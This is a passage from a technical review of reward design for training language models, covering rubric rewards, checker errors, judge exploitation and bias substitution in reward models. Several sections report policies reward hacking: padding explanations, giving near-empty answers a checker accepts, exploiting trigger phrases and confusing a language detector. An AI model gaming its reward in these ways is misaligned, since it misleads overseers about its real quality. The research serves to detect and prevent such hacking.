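| Same criteria in all-or-nothing groups | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Protocol-level rubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Protocol-level rubric with partial credit | 35.1 | 36.3 |
| One overall score for the whole checklist | 34.9 | 36.7 |

A protocol-level rubric is the checklist rewritten as two to five groups that follow the stages of a medical decision. Each group ends with a failure clause, such as "delays urgent care", that cancels the group's points if it applies. With a plain sum of the checklist points, the policy learned to write answers four times as long, often with the key decision hard to find or missing.

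The researchers' edits to the untrained model's answers showed that the incentive existed before training. Mentioning one more checklist item without discussing it raised the summed reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. When the same criteria were scored in all-or-nothing groups, the extra mention lowered the reward by 0.3.

Partial credit and a single overall score did about as well as strict groups, so the benefit doesn't come from strictness. In all three methods, no criterion earns its own separate points. But none of them came close to the untrained model's appropriateness, and the protocol-level rubric recovered only 10.8 of the 28.1 points lost. The groups' scores are still added together, so longer answers can still earn more.

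Ordinary fine-tuning on example responses from the same rubric dataset scored 66.3 on appropriateness and had about the same coverage as training with the protocol-level rubric, but it did worse on two tests of medical and scientific knowledge. A developer with good example answers should still try fine-tuning on them before training on a rubric.

Sums reduced appropriateness by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but increased it by 16.0 in writing, an improvement the researchers couldn't explain. A sum generally makes sense where people would accept one quality in exchange for another, but few patients would accept a missed emergency in exchange for advice on hydration.

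### What developers report

In accounts from 2025 and 2026, developers more often describe separating the signals by task or training stage than adding them together. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) reports that a first version of DeepSeek's R1 reasoning model, trained only on exact checks of answers and format, mixed languages in its responses. For R1 itself, DeepSeek used the checks first and added fine-tuning and preference learning in the final stages to improve the writing. DeepSeek calls its exact checks "rule-based rewards", a term OpenAI uses for a quite different method based on propositions.

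The developers of *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) match the reward to the task.

| Task | Source of reward |
|---|---|
| Logic, code and following instructions | Rule-based program |
| Science and mathematics | Language model that verifies the answer |
| Tasks without a checkable answer | Reward model that compares the response with a fixed reference |
| Research reports | Judge with a rubric |

On science and mathematics, using the language model gave results 2.0% better on average than using a standard answer-matching program. This fits Tao and colleagues' finding that such programs reject many correct answers. In their test, however, the best program did better than a language model trained to verify answers.

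*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes an even stricter separation. DeepSeek trained specialists in areas such as mathematics and programming, then trained a single model to imitate more than ten of them on outputs that the single model generated. According to the report, this avoids the loss of performance that often comes from mixing tasks in one round of reinforcement learning. It also removes the need to put a maths checker and a writing score on the same scale, but it requires training and running all the specialists.

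Some developers combine a checker and a reward model on the same response. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026), a report on an 8-billion-parameter model for company use, describes training on checkable instructions. Some responses met the formal constraints but were poor in other ways, so the developers added a penalty for those that a reward model scored below a threshold. The threshold that worked best was set separately for each prompt, as the average score of eight responses from a stronger model. This accounts for reward-model scores not being comparable between prompts. This penalty worked better than a length penalty, a stronger penalty for drifting from the starting policy, or a judge's score from 1 to 10.

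Two other papers support mixing. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) cites a project in which exact checks for closed problems and rubrics for open questions worked better together than either did alone. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), which proposes its own mixed reward, cites technical reports, including ones from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, as signs that rubrics, language-model judges and programs are all useful in large-scale training. So mixing is common, but developers rarely publish tests that isolate the effect of how they combine the signals.

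For the chat assistant, the rule about asking before deleting files works well as a gate, because a program can check the action log and will seldom be wrong. Serious help with weapons should also earn zero reward, however helpful the response is, but the judge's errors matter more there. If the judge wrongly flags 6% of harmless chemistry answers, a gate gives those answers zero and trains the assistant to avoid the subject, so developers should measure that error rate before using the gate. The reward model can then rank the responses that pass the gates according to how clear they are.

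## How training exploits errors in rules and checkers

However a developer combines a checker with a reward model, the checker's mistakes become part of the reward. A false positive rewards a wrong response, and a false negative denies reward to a correct one. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies of such errors in language-model training and concluded that the harm depends less on how often a checker errs than on whether the policy can learn to trigger the errors.

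### Why random errors mostly slow learning

Suppose a checker accepts 5% of wrong answers and rejects 30% of right ones, at random. A right answer then earns 0.70 on average and a wrong one 0.05. With a false-positive rate FP and a false-negative rate FN, the difference is

$$J = (1 - \mathrm{FN}) - \mathrm{FP} = 1 - \mathrm{FP} - \mathrm{FN}$$

which is 0.65 here and 1 for a perfect checker.

GRPO scores each answer relative to its group, so only this difference matters. If half the answers in a group are right, the average reward is 0.375. Right answers score 0.325 above that on average, and wrong answers score 0.325 below it. With a perfect checker, both gaps would be 0.5. The errors therefore multiply the learning signal by 0.65 without changing its direction.

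Many versions of GRPO divide by the group's standard deviation, which changes this factor. When 90% of answers are right, the standard deviation is 0.48 with the noisy checker and 0.30 with a perfect one. The gap between right and wrong answers is then 1.35 instead of 3.33, so about 40% of the signal remains, and noise slows the last part of training most.

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) analyses how $J$ affects training in a simplified model of GRPO. The policy improves towards full accuracy if $J$ is positive, drifts without direction if it is zero, and gets worse if it is negative. In the paper's experiments on writing Python code, learning reversed at about $J = 0$. The result assumes that the policy sometimes produces right answers to begin with, since training can't reinforce an answer that never appears.

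Some models tolerate a lot of random error. Gupta and Joshi cite a Qwen model that rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on a maths test when the rewards for 40% of questions were reversed, which makes $J$ 0.2. With correct rewards it reached 75.9%. But a Llama model of similar size collapsed when 30% were reversed, where $J$ is 0.4. Developers also train for a limited time, so slower learning often means a worse final model.

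### When the policy can learn to trigger an error

The calculation of $J$ assumes that the error rates stay the same during training. Suppose a judge accepts any answer containing a stock phrase, that 1% of wrong answers contain it at first, and that the judge makes no other mistakes. $J$ starts at 0.99. But the phrase guarantees a reward, so training makes it more common. Once every answer contains it, the judge accepts everything, so the false-positive rate is 100% and $J$ is zero.

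In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) added errors to an exact checker for sums of decimal numbers. The two language models they trained started at about 20% accuracy and reached about 90% with the exact checker.

| Error added to the checker | Effect on true accuracy |
|---|---|
| Gives the wrong verdict at random | Slower learning, usually with similar final accuracy |
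| Rejects right answers in a common format | Slower learning, because the model first has to drop the format |
| Rejects right answers in English | Much slower learning; one model switches to Chinese and the other learns to confuse the language detector |
| Accepts wrong answers close to the right one | Rises, then stalls |
| Accepts any answer with a certain polite opening | Rises, then stalls |
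| Accepts any answer with a certain programming word | Collapses to almost zero |

The last two errors work the same way, but the policy learned different habits from them. The policy could add the polite opening and still do the arithmetic. The programming word came with imitation code and made-up output, so rewarding the word also rewarded a bad method. Egashira and colleagues found that a trigger is most dangerous when it is already common and the answers containing it are worse than average. If such a trigger is rare, correct rewards for other answers tend to eliminate it.

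One comparison shows why a checker's error rate is a poor guide to its effect on training. Accuracy stalled when models were trained with a checker that accepted near misses on both sides of the right answer. A version that accepted near misses on only one side made fewer errors, but the models trained with it did worse, probably because the one-sided errors taught them to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

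The researchers planted these errors, and many natural ones are harder to exploit. Gupta and Joshi describe faulty unit tests that raised the training reward by 8.4 points while accuracy on new problems barely changed. The tests accepted some wrong programs, but the policy didn't learn to write more of them.

### Rules and language models as maths checkers

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, compared checkers on mathematics. As in Tao and colleagues' test, rule-based programs rarely accepted a wrong answer, and more than 99% of the answers they accepted were right. But they accepted only 86% of right answers on average, and 78% on a harder dataset. They also rejected more right answers from stronger models, so this problem will probably grow as models improve.

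The researchers then had a small language model recheck every answer the program rejected. Average accuracy on six maths tests rose from 55.0% to 57.3%, and training took 25.7% longer. To improve the result, they fine-tuned a model of the same size to check answers. Among the answers the program had rejected, it recognised 62% of the right ones, up from 49%, and the answers it accepted were more often right.

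Training with this more accurate checker went worse. After about 450 steps the reward jumped, while accuracy as judged by GPT-4o fell steeply. The policy had learned to give nearly empty answers, which the checker accepted. The best checkpoint reached only 55.6%.

Huang and colleagues also tested many checkers on 13 kinds of fake answer. Checkers that write out their reasoning before the verdict were easier to fool than those that give only a verdict. One reasoning checker was at least as accurate on ordinary answers as a verdict-only checker, but it accepted 28.5% of one kind of fake answer, while the verdict-only checker accepted 1.1%. When the researchers trained a policy with the verdict-only checker, the checker's rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's.

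This supports using verdict-only checkers, but the evidence comes from one training run with a fairly small policy. The original, untuned checker accepted about a quarter of the fake answers in several of these tests. The policy never exploited this weakness, but a stronger policy might.

### A task with an exact true score

GPT-4o can misjudge which answers are right. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using a task whose true score a program can compute. A language model explains why an access-control policy allowed or blocked a request, citing features such as the user's role. The program checks all 124,416 possible requests to find which features determined the decision. The true score rewards citing those features and no others.

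The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model with this score and with flawed versions of it. The model's true score was 0.73 before training. Where the table gives two final scores, they come from separate runs.

| What the checker rewarded | How often it preferred the worse explanation | True score after training |
|---|---|---|
| The true score | 0% | 0.84, 0.91 |
| Citing enough features to determine the decision | 21% | 0.67, 0.64 |
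| Citing the relevant features, with no penalty for extra ones | 13% | 0.69 |
| Stating the right decision | 50% | 0.71 |
| The true score, but misreading 5% of features | 4% | 0.82 |
| The true score, but misreading 15% of features | 14% | 0.68, 0.65 |
| The true score, but treating some similar features as the same | 3% | 0.84, 0.81 |

Citing every feature is always enough to determine the decision, so the policy in the second row learned to pad its explanations. In one case it cited eight features when three mattered. At the end of one run, this checker's average score was 0.94, but the true score was 0.67. Stating the right decision was so easy that nearly every response earned full reward, which left 137 of the 150 training steps with no signal.

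Misreading 15% of features did about as much damage as the error that led to padding. With ten features per explanation, the misreadings affected about 80% of responses. A developer would notice this problem because the noisy checker's own score fell along with the true score, whereas the padded explanations scored almost perfectly.

Before training anything, a developer can measure how often a checker prefers the worse explanation. For the same amount of misranking that reached the policy, checkers that tended to score too high did 2.3 times as much damage as those that tended to score too low. A language-model judge that scored slightly low and misranked 9% of pairs did no measurable harm, although the researchers had informally expected the policy to exploit it.

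The size of the damage is less certain. In the original experiments, training with the checker that rewarded padding lowered accuracy by 0.22 points compared with training on the true score. In ten further runs with different software, it lowered accuracy every time, but by only 0.02 to 0.10 points. The audit is therefore better for choosing between checkers than for predicting how much a flawed one will reduce accuracy.

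### Errors that many prompts share

Under the exact solution for training with a drift penalty, two answers with the same reward keep their original ratio of probabilities. Suppose a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and, another 5% of the time, a wrong answer that the checker mistakenly accepts. Training that eliminates every rejected answer would leave only these two. The model would then give the right answer 89% of the time and the wrong one 11% of the time, which is still a ratio of eight to one.

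In practice the ratio can change, because the same network weights produce the answers to every prompt. If the checker accepts a wrong answer to one prompt, training can make that answer more likely on other prompts too, and if the checker rejects it, training can make it less likely. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) studied this with a tiny transformer and 64 multiplication problems. For each problem, the checker accepted the right answer and one wrong answer.

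| Wrong answer the checker accepted | Share of rewarded answers that were wrong, after training | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A different one for each problem | 2.5% | 97% |
| The same one for all problems | 16% | 84% |

The share that was wrong started at about 13%, and the false-positive rate was the same in both cases. The difference disappeared when the researchers gave each problem its own copy of the network.

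They then trained a model with both types of error and compared two repairs that removed the same number of errors. Accuracy was 98.7% after removing the shared error and 90.9% after removing the isolated ones. With a larger step size, the gap grew to 38 points. At the smaller step size, most of the gap also appeared in a policy with separate parameters for each problem, so sharing parameters across problems clearly mattered only at the larger step size.

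The network had only about 100,000 parameters, and results varied widely between runs. With the fully shared error, the final wrong share ranged from 2% to 56%. With large step sizes, even isolated errors grew. The study still gives a good reason to repair repeated errors first. If a judge credits the same empty disclaimer on thousands of medical questions, that error probably matters more than the same number of unrelated mistakes.

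### When a judge gives undeserved credit

Rubrics have both problems, since the judges that apply them make errors and many of their criteria recur across prompts. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, where each question had its own rubric. In each field, they trained one policy with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and another with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three stronger models from different companies then regraded the answers.

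Every 25 steps, the researchers identified the criteria for which a policy had newly earned credit. They then measured how much of this credit, weighted by the rubric's points, all three panel models rejected.

| Field | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science | Rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Before training, the weak judge's undeserved credits made up only about 10% of its medical verdicts and 20% of its science verdicts, which gave little indication of how much training would increase them. The figures in the table are probably underestimates, because a single panel model could prevent a credit from counting as wrong. The rise in medicine was almost the same for policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters, so a larger policy didn't solve the problem.

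The damage also appeared on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark. The policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450, while the policy trained with the strong judge kept nearly all of its gains.

Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 cases of undeserved credit by cause. In 36% of cases, the judge accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion. In 35%, it credited something the answer only implied or left unsupported, and in 29% it accepted a related point instead of the specific one required. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, in nearly the same proportions. Splitting criteria that have several parts would probably help with the first problem, but if the reward adds up the separate items, splitting also creates more easy points for the policy to earn.

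### What the rubric leaves out

A judge that applies a rubric perfectly can still reward worse answers if the rubric omits something important. The same three panel models compared the untrained model's answers with those of the medical policy trained using the strong judge. They preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they didn't.

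On scales from 1 to 7, the trained policy gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. The rubrics probably encouraged this, because 90.2% of their weight was for including something and only 8.6% for being correct or avoiding a fault. Listing facts that an answer should mention is much easier than listing every way it could mislead.

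The researchers ran each setting once and didn't test whether rebalancing the rubric would help. The judges without a rubric were language models, and their instructions stressed conciseness and factual errors. Doctors might like the longer answers more than these judges did. Using a stronger judge in training reduced the harm. Overall quality fell by 0.95 points in medicine and 0.31 in science with the strong judge, compared with 2.26 and 1.65 with the weak one.

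Errors by the judge and omissions from the rubric need different repairs. Suppose an answer about a baby's fever says only that fevers can be serious, and the judge credits it for advising urgent care. A better judge would fix that. But if the answer also recommends a dangerous dose and no criterion covers doses, even a perfect judge would not lower its score for the dose. A developer can separate the two problems by having a stronger judge grade the same answers twice, once with the rubric and once without it.

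### Improving the checker

The table lists repairs that change the checker or correct for its errors.

| Repair | Result | Cost or limit | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recheck the program's rejections with a small model | 2.6–2.8 points higher accuracy in one study | 6% more time per step; the study didn't report the model's false positives | Gupta and Joshi |
| Correct the reward for known error rates | 1.2–2.8 points higher accuracy with real checkers | Untested against errors the policy can trigger | Gupta and Joshi |
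| Train the judge on known exploits | Prevented all eight collapses seen without it | A new search found exploits that worked 9–31% of the time | Gupta and Joshi |
| Use an exact checker on some steps | One step in ten was mostly enough to prevent a stall, but preventing a collapse took one in two | Needs an exact checker; the policy usually keeps the trigger | Egashira and colleagues |

A stronger judge is the simplest fix for undeserved credit, but it takes more computation to run and doesn't correct omissions. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) notes that earlier work supplemented rule-based checks with a preference reward or a judge's check of the user's intent, which required extra memory and computation. However, a reward model that favours long answers would make padding worse.

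Gupta and Joshi found only seven studies that tested defences against exploitable false positives during training, each on one task or a few models. Of the 46 studies that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model. None of the defences has a strong record across different models and types of error.

### Dropping criteria and stopping early

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) removes a random 30–50% of the criteria from the reward at each training step. It scores all answers to a prompt on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable. A template that satisfies one generic criterion then earns points only when that criterion is kept. The method needs no extra judge calls.

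The researchers trained models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and tracked the models' progress on separate questions with a stronger judge that costs about 20 times as much. The table shows the stronger judge's scores for an 8-billion-parameter model.

| Field and method | Best score at any point | Average over steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, full rubric | 31.2% | 28.2% |
| Medicine, half the criteria dropped | 31.5% | 30.1% |
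| Science, full rubric | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| Science, half the criteria dropped | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Criterion dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. In both fields, stopping the ordinary run at its best point would have been better than continuing with dropout. Dropout is therefore most useful when a developer can't tell when to stop training.

Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If two criteria express the same requirement and each has a 50% chance of removal, both are removed only a quarter of the time. Removing them together raises this to half, and that version did better at every model size. Giving more weight to the criteria on which answers differed most produced a result of 27.0%, worse than leaving the medical rubric unchanged. Each result comes from one run.

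Mahmoud and colleagues offer a way to decide when to stop without a stronger judge. They show the policy the rubric $C$, have it write answers $y$ to prompts $x$, and average, per token,

$$\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi(y \mid x, C)$$

The result is normally negative because the policy is less likely to write these answers without the rubric than with it. The result rises towards zero as the policy learns to meet the criteria unprompted, and training should stop when the rise stops. In all four runs, the result peaked within 100 steps of the panel's highest score, whereas the weak judge's reward kept rising until the end or close to it.

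The benefit was small in the medical runs with a weak judge. Stopping at the signal lost at most 0.13% in panel score, compared with 0.45–1.81% for choosing the checkpoint with the highest training reward. The signal also can't detect what the rubric omits, because it measures progress only towards the rubric. With the strong judge, the signal kept improving to the end of training, even though the panel preferred the untrained model's answers when grading without the rubric.

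### Revising the rules during training

Correcting an omission means changing the rubric. Yang and colleagues cite earlier work that added a fixed set of criteria for known faults, but people have to write those criteria. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest adding such criteria or updating rubrics as the policy changes, but they didn't test either idea.

The evidence is somewhat better for programs that grade software tasks. In work that Gupta and Joshi review, tightening the graders for AI agents reduced the exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8% without lowering task success. Another project repaired 9 of 11 exploitable coding tasks for $3.60. Most of this work evaluated existing models, so it doesn't show whether a policy in training would find new exploits.

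For the chat assistant, developers could pause training at intervals and have people read a sample of the answers whose reward rose most, without seeing the rubric. Developers should first add criteria for faults that recur across many prompts, and rescore saved good and bad answers after each change to check that the new criterion doesn't penalise the good ones. The main drawback is the time reviewers need.

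## Testing for spurious cues and generalization

A new criterion or penalty can fix the fault it targets but cause another. Detecting the new fault requires training policies with and without the change and comparing their behavior, since the reward model's scores on old examples can look fine in both cases.

### Comparing four versions

A fair test starts from one policy and trains four versions of it.

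| Version | Hospital robot | Chat assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Learned reward only | Score from staff comparisons | Reward model's score |
| Rules only | Fixed reward for a delivery that satisfies the formula | Checkers' verdicts |
| Plain sum | Learned score minus a penalty for each violation | Reward model's score plus points for each rule |
| Structured combination | Reward machine with a learned score on delivery | Gate, with the reward model ranking whatever passes |

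Testing the symbolic specification and the learned reward model separately shows what each contributes. Comparing their structured combination with a simple sum of the two rewards shows whether an improvement comes from the structure or just from having both signals. The HERO experiments included all four kinds of reward.

The versions should use equal compute, so if a checker makes each training step take 25% longer, the version without it should get 25% more steps. Developers should also put the same effort into tuning each version, because a sum with a badly chosen weight is easy to beat.

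Results vary between training runs, so each version needs several runs. Each version also needs about 430 independent test cases for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between failure rates of 5% and 10%.

The final judges should be people or models that played no part in training, and they should grade some answers without the rubric, since rubrics can omit important criteria. Some tasks should also stay out of training and tuning. In the Formula 1 test, one set of weights fitted past races well but did much worse on a new one.

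### A length penalty that reduced accuracy

A length penalty is one of the simplest rules to add to a learned reward. Lamparth and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with a strong open reward model and a length penalty. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward per hundred tokens and repeated each setting four times.

| Measure | No penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
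| Average answer length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 56% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 80% | 84% |
| How well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) | 0.72 | 0.65 |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, and sycophancy didn't change measurably. Someone who tested only length and multiple-choice accuracy would therefore have judged the penalty a success. Training without the penalty left confidence and trivia accuracy at the starting model's level, so reinforcement learning alone doesn't explain the damage.

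Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. The penalty reduced the reward for one cue, and training shifted towards another cue correlated with it. This likely happened because leaving out caveats both shortens an answer and makes it sound more confident, and reward models tend to favour confident-sounding answers.

The experiment used one small policy and one reward model, and it tested only a penalty added to the reward model's score. A gate that rejected long answers, which the experiment did not test, could create the same incentive to drop caveats.

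### Why a fixed test set can't detect substitution

Developers usually evaluate a reward model on a fixed set of answers, for example by measuring how often it prefers the better answer or how strongly its scores correlate with length. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no measurement of this kind can distinguish a removed bias from a relocated one, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer in the set.

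The outcome of training also depends on what the starting policy tends to write. Suppose two models, A and B, give three kinds of answer to a question.

| Answer | Original score | Score after length penalty | Share in model A at the start | Share in model B at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long and right | 6 | 2 | 50% | 50% |
| Short and right | 4 | 3 | 45% | 5% |
| Short, confident and wrong | 2 | 1 | 5% | 45% |

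The original and penalised scores both rank every right answer above the wrong one, so the reward is 100% accurate with either. With $\beta = 1$, full training on the original scores leaves under 1% wrong answers in model A and 2% in model B. Training on the penalised scores leaves 1% in model A but 21% in model B. Model B rarely writes short right answers, so the penalty shifts much of its probability to short wrong ones.

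The fixed test gives the same result for both models because they share the reward and the test answers. The proof uses the same idea, with four starting policies that lead to four different outcomes under one reward and one test set.

To tell these outcomes apart, a developer has to train one policy on the original reward and another on the edited reward, then collect new answers from both. The developer then compares the true quality of the two sets of answers and how much of each cue on a list they contain.

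| | Other cues stay the same | Another cue changes |
|---|---|---|
| Quality rises | The edit removed the bias | The edit helped but also introduced a bias |
| Quality falls | The edit went too far | Harmful substitution |

A version that needs less compute skips the training and instead generates many answers to each prompt, then keeps the one with the highest reward, a method called best-of-N. Lamparth and colleagues recommend using at least two different starting policies and tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy.

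This test can still miss a substitution if the new cue isn't on the list, or if the cue's spread changes but its average doesn't. The test also needs a measure of quality that is independent of the reward. Reference answers provide one for trivia questions, but for tact or clarity the developer has to rely on people or another judge.

Reward models with similar accuracy on a fixed test can produce policies that perform very differently. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared an ordinary reward model with InfoRM, an earlier design meant to filter out irrelevant information. On unfamiliar math problems, the ordinary model scored the better solution higher 83.0% of the time, and InfoRM did so 82.5% of the time. But the policy trained with the ordinary model solved 83.1% of such problems, while the one trained with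 InfoRM solved 49.9%.

### What 30 published methods measured

Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published methods for reducing bias in preference learning. None of the papers reported enough evidence to show that the method had removed a bias instead of shifting it elsewhere. In five cases, quality fell in at least one setting, though in two of these the drop appeared only when Lamparth and colleagues repeated the tests. Another 12 papers reported better answers but didn't track a stated list of other cues. The remaining 13 didn't measure the quality of the resulting policy's answers. No paper measured confidence in those answers.

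One of the repeated tests shows what these gaps can hide, though the gaps don't mean that the methods failed. The method tested adjusts rewards until they no longer depend on length across a whole dataset, and it cut the average strength of the correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04. But a policy learns to choose among answers to the same prompt. When the researchers compared such answers, the four strongest reward models all favoured short ones after the adjustment, and three had a stronger length bias than before.

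Cues can also be linked in unexpected ways. Among 14,375 answers from eight language models about personal disputes, those that took the user's side were on average 125 characters shorter than the rest. A length penalty could therefore favour flattery in some settings, although it didn't measurably do so in the training experiment.

### Changing one cue and keeping the content

A tester can check whether a reward depends on a particular cue by changing only that cue. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) did this with school maths problems. Each problem had a right answer of about 170 words, a wrong answer of similar length, and a right answer padded to about 480 words. A reward model with no length bias would score the short and padded right answers above the wrong one equally often.

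An older reward model scored the padded answers higher. Several newer ones sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long right one. Their developers had selected training data to remove the bias toward length and had apparently overcorrected.

Maths suits this test because a tester can confirm that the longer answer is still right. With open-ended questions, rewriting an answer usually changes more than its length. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) note in *Beyond Reward Hacking* that it is hard to work out what a 100-word response would have been at 50 words.

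Planting a cue avoids this problem because testers know exactly what the reward model should ignore. Wang and colleagues added "Yes, you are right." to the preferred answer in 80% of training pairs and to the rejected answer in the other 20%. The phrase predicts approval but doesn't affect quality. However, a stock phrase is easier to isolate than real flattery, so passing this test is only weak evidence that a method can handle subtler cues.

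The trained policy needs the same kind of test. For the chat assistant, developers can ask a question with and without a wrong guess from the user and count how often the guess changes a right answer to a wrong one.

### Repairing the reward model instead of adding rules

The main alternative to adding a rule is to train the reward model to ignore the cue. If the cue is length, for example, Wang and colleagues sort answers into short, medium and long groups, and penalise the reward model during training if its scores are distributed differently across the groups. If longer answers are better on average, this penalty also removes some information about quality. A second version therefore makes the comparison separately for preferred and rejected answers.

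After training with the planted phrase, the researchers sampled 50 answers to each test prompt. The phrase appeared in all 50 answers for 93% of prompts with an ordinary reward model, 63% with the first version and 20% with the second.

The side effects on accuracy depended on the data. On film reviews, where the planted bias linked positive ratings to a topic such as music, the second version lowered average accuracy from about 74% to 59%, while the first raised it to 88%. On restaurant reviews, both versions raised accuracy to well over 90%. A developer would have to test both versions for each new use.

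This method works only on cues that someone has named. Yang and colleagues avoid the need for a list of cues by splitting the reward model's internal representation of an answer into two parts and calculating the reward from only one. They train a second network to predict people's choices from the other part, and they adjust the representation to make those predictions fail. They intend the unused part to hold irrelevant details.

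A planted opening phrase lowered this model's accuracy by 1.7 percentage points and an ordinary reward model's by 11.4. Without planted cues, this model picked the better answer in 85.6% of unfamiliar maths comparisons, compared with 83.0% for the ordinary model. Policies trained with this model solved 89.6% of unfamiliar problems, compared with 83.1% for policies trained with the ordinary model.

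These are good results, but the method has no direct way to identify a spurious cue. A cue that predicts approval helps the used part make its predictions, and the second network pushes such information out of the unused part. The method also limits how much information the used part can hold, which may exclude weak cues, but a strong one could easily remain.

Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) prove in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* that the two kinds of information can be separated without naming the cue, provided that there are several labellers who all respond to the intended qualities and no spurious cue influences all of them. If all the hospital's reviewers favour confident answers, their comparisons cannot show that confidence is spurious. The proof also assumes that each labeller's reward is a weighted sum of hidden factors.

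In their text experiments, Ng and colleagues used the easier setting, in which the developer names the cue. They varied how often a planted phrase of agreement accompanied the right answer and recorded the lowest accuracy, which was 63% for their method, 54% for that of Wang and colleagues, 47% for an ordinary reward model and 49% for random scores. They used small reward models and didn't train any policies with them.

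### Subtracting a cue from a finished reward model

Fein and colleagues repair a reward model without retraining it. They collect pairs of answers that differ in one cue and average the difference in the model's internal activations. This gives a direction $\mathbf{p}$, scaled to length 1, that represents the cue. They then remove that direction from the activations $\mathbf{h}$ of every new answer before the model scores it:

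$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} - (\mathbf{p}^\top \mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{p}$$

If the activations are (3, 4) and the first coordinate represents length, the result is (0, 4).

The method reduced biases related to length and expressions of uncertainty and, in some models, bias related to the position of an answer. When the researchers used it to pick the best of 64 answers, the average strength of the correlation between reward and length for a given prompt fell from 0.10 to 0.04. Quality, adjusted for length, improved with four of the five reward models and fell with the fifth. Removing the length direction lowered average accuracy on a general benchmark from 70.1% to 69.3%.

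Fein and colleagues found that subtraction didn't work for sycophancy. They took questions on which a reward model preferred the right answer and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The five reward models then favoured the user's wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases. Subtracting the direction for agreement also made the reward models less likely to favour agreeing with users who were right. The reward models also slightly preferred the writing styles of particular language models, and Fein and colleagues expect that subtraction won't remove these preferences either.

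For the chat assistant, subtraction is worth trying on length and needless confidence because it takes little effort and is easy to undo. It can't replace requirements, because a reward model with no length bias may still score a dangerous answer highly.

### New combinations of known subtasks

The best evidence for logical structure comes from tasks that combine familiar steps in new ways. Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *Compositional Reinforcement Learning from Logical Specifications*, turn a specification into a graph whose points are places to reach and whose links are subtasks. Their method, DiRL, trains a small policy for each link and estimates the probability $P$ that it succeeds. Each link then has the cost

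$$c = -\log P$$

Adding these costs corresponds to multiplying the probabilities, so a standard shortest-path search finds the plan with the highest estimated chance of success. Suppose the hospital robot can use either of two pharmacies. It reaches the nearer one in 99% of attempts but gets from there to the ward in only 80%, which gives a 79% success rate overall. For the farther one, both rates are 95%, which gives 90% overall, so the robot should use that one.

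DiRL trains a link's policy only when the search needs it, and starts training from the positions where the previous policy ended. In a simulated building with 16 rooms, it learned five increasingly long specifications, and the experience it needed grew roughly in proportion to the size of the graph. The other methods, including several based on reward machines, failed from the third specification onwards. DiRL also learned to pick up and place a block with a simulated robot arm, and again did much better than the others.

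The method assumes that a simulator can restart from any state it has already visited. It also follows the same plan from everywhere in a region, which may not be optimal. It trains for one specification at a time, so a new task requires more training.

Later systems train a single policy to follow formulas it has never seen. *One Subgoal at a Time* (Guo, Işık and colleagues, 2025) splits each formula into steps, each with something to reach and things to avoid, and gives the policy only the current step. Longer formulas therefore don't make the policy's input less like what it was trained on. On four complex formulas in a simulated navigation task, the policy succeeded 98% of the time on average, compared with 87% for the best alternative.

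A policy that sees only one step of its task can be at a disadvantage when an early choice affects a later one. Jackermeier, Giuri and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations*, tested this in a world where entering a purple zone made every green zone disappear. On three tasks that required planning ahead, the one-step method succeeded in 49–65% of attempts. Their policy, which also sees the later steps, succeeded in 92–94%.

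Their policy also worked on new combinations of conditions. It trained on goals with at most two conditions at once, such as being in region A with a crate. On six tasks that required unfamiliar combinations of three, such as being in region A with both a crate and a vase, it succeeded in 77–97% of attempts. The alternatives succeeded in 4–78%.

All of these experiments were simulations in which the system had correct labels. They mostly compared different ways of using a specification, so they don't show that formulas generalise better than a learned reward. The earlier robot-workspace experiment is more direct evidence, because learned propositions combined by logic solved tasks that a learned whole-task reward could not.

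### Situations the rules have no words for

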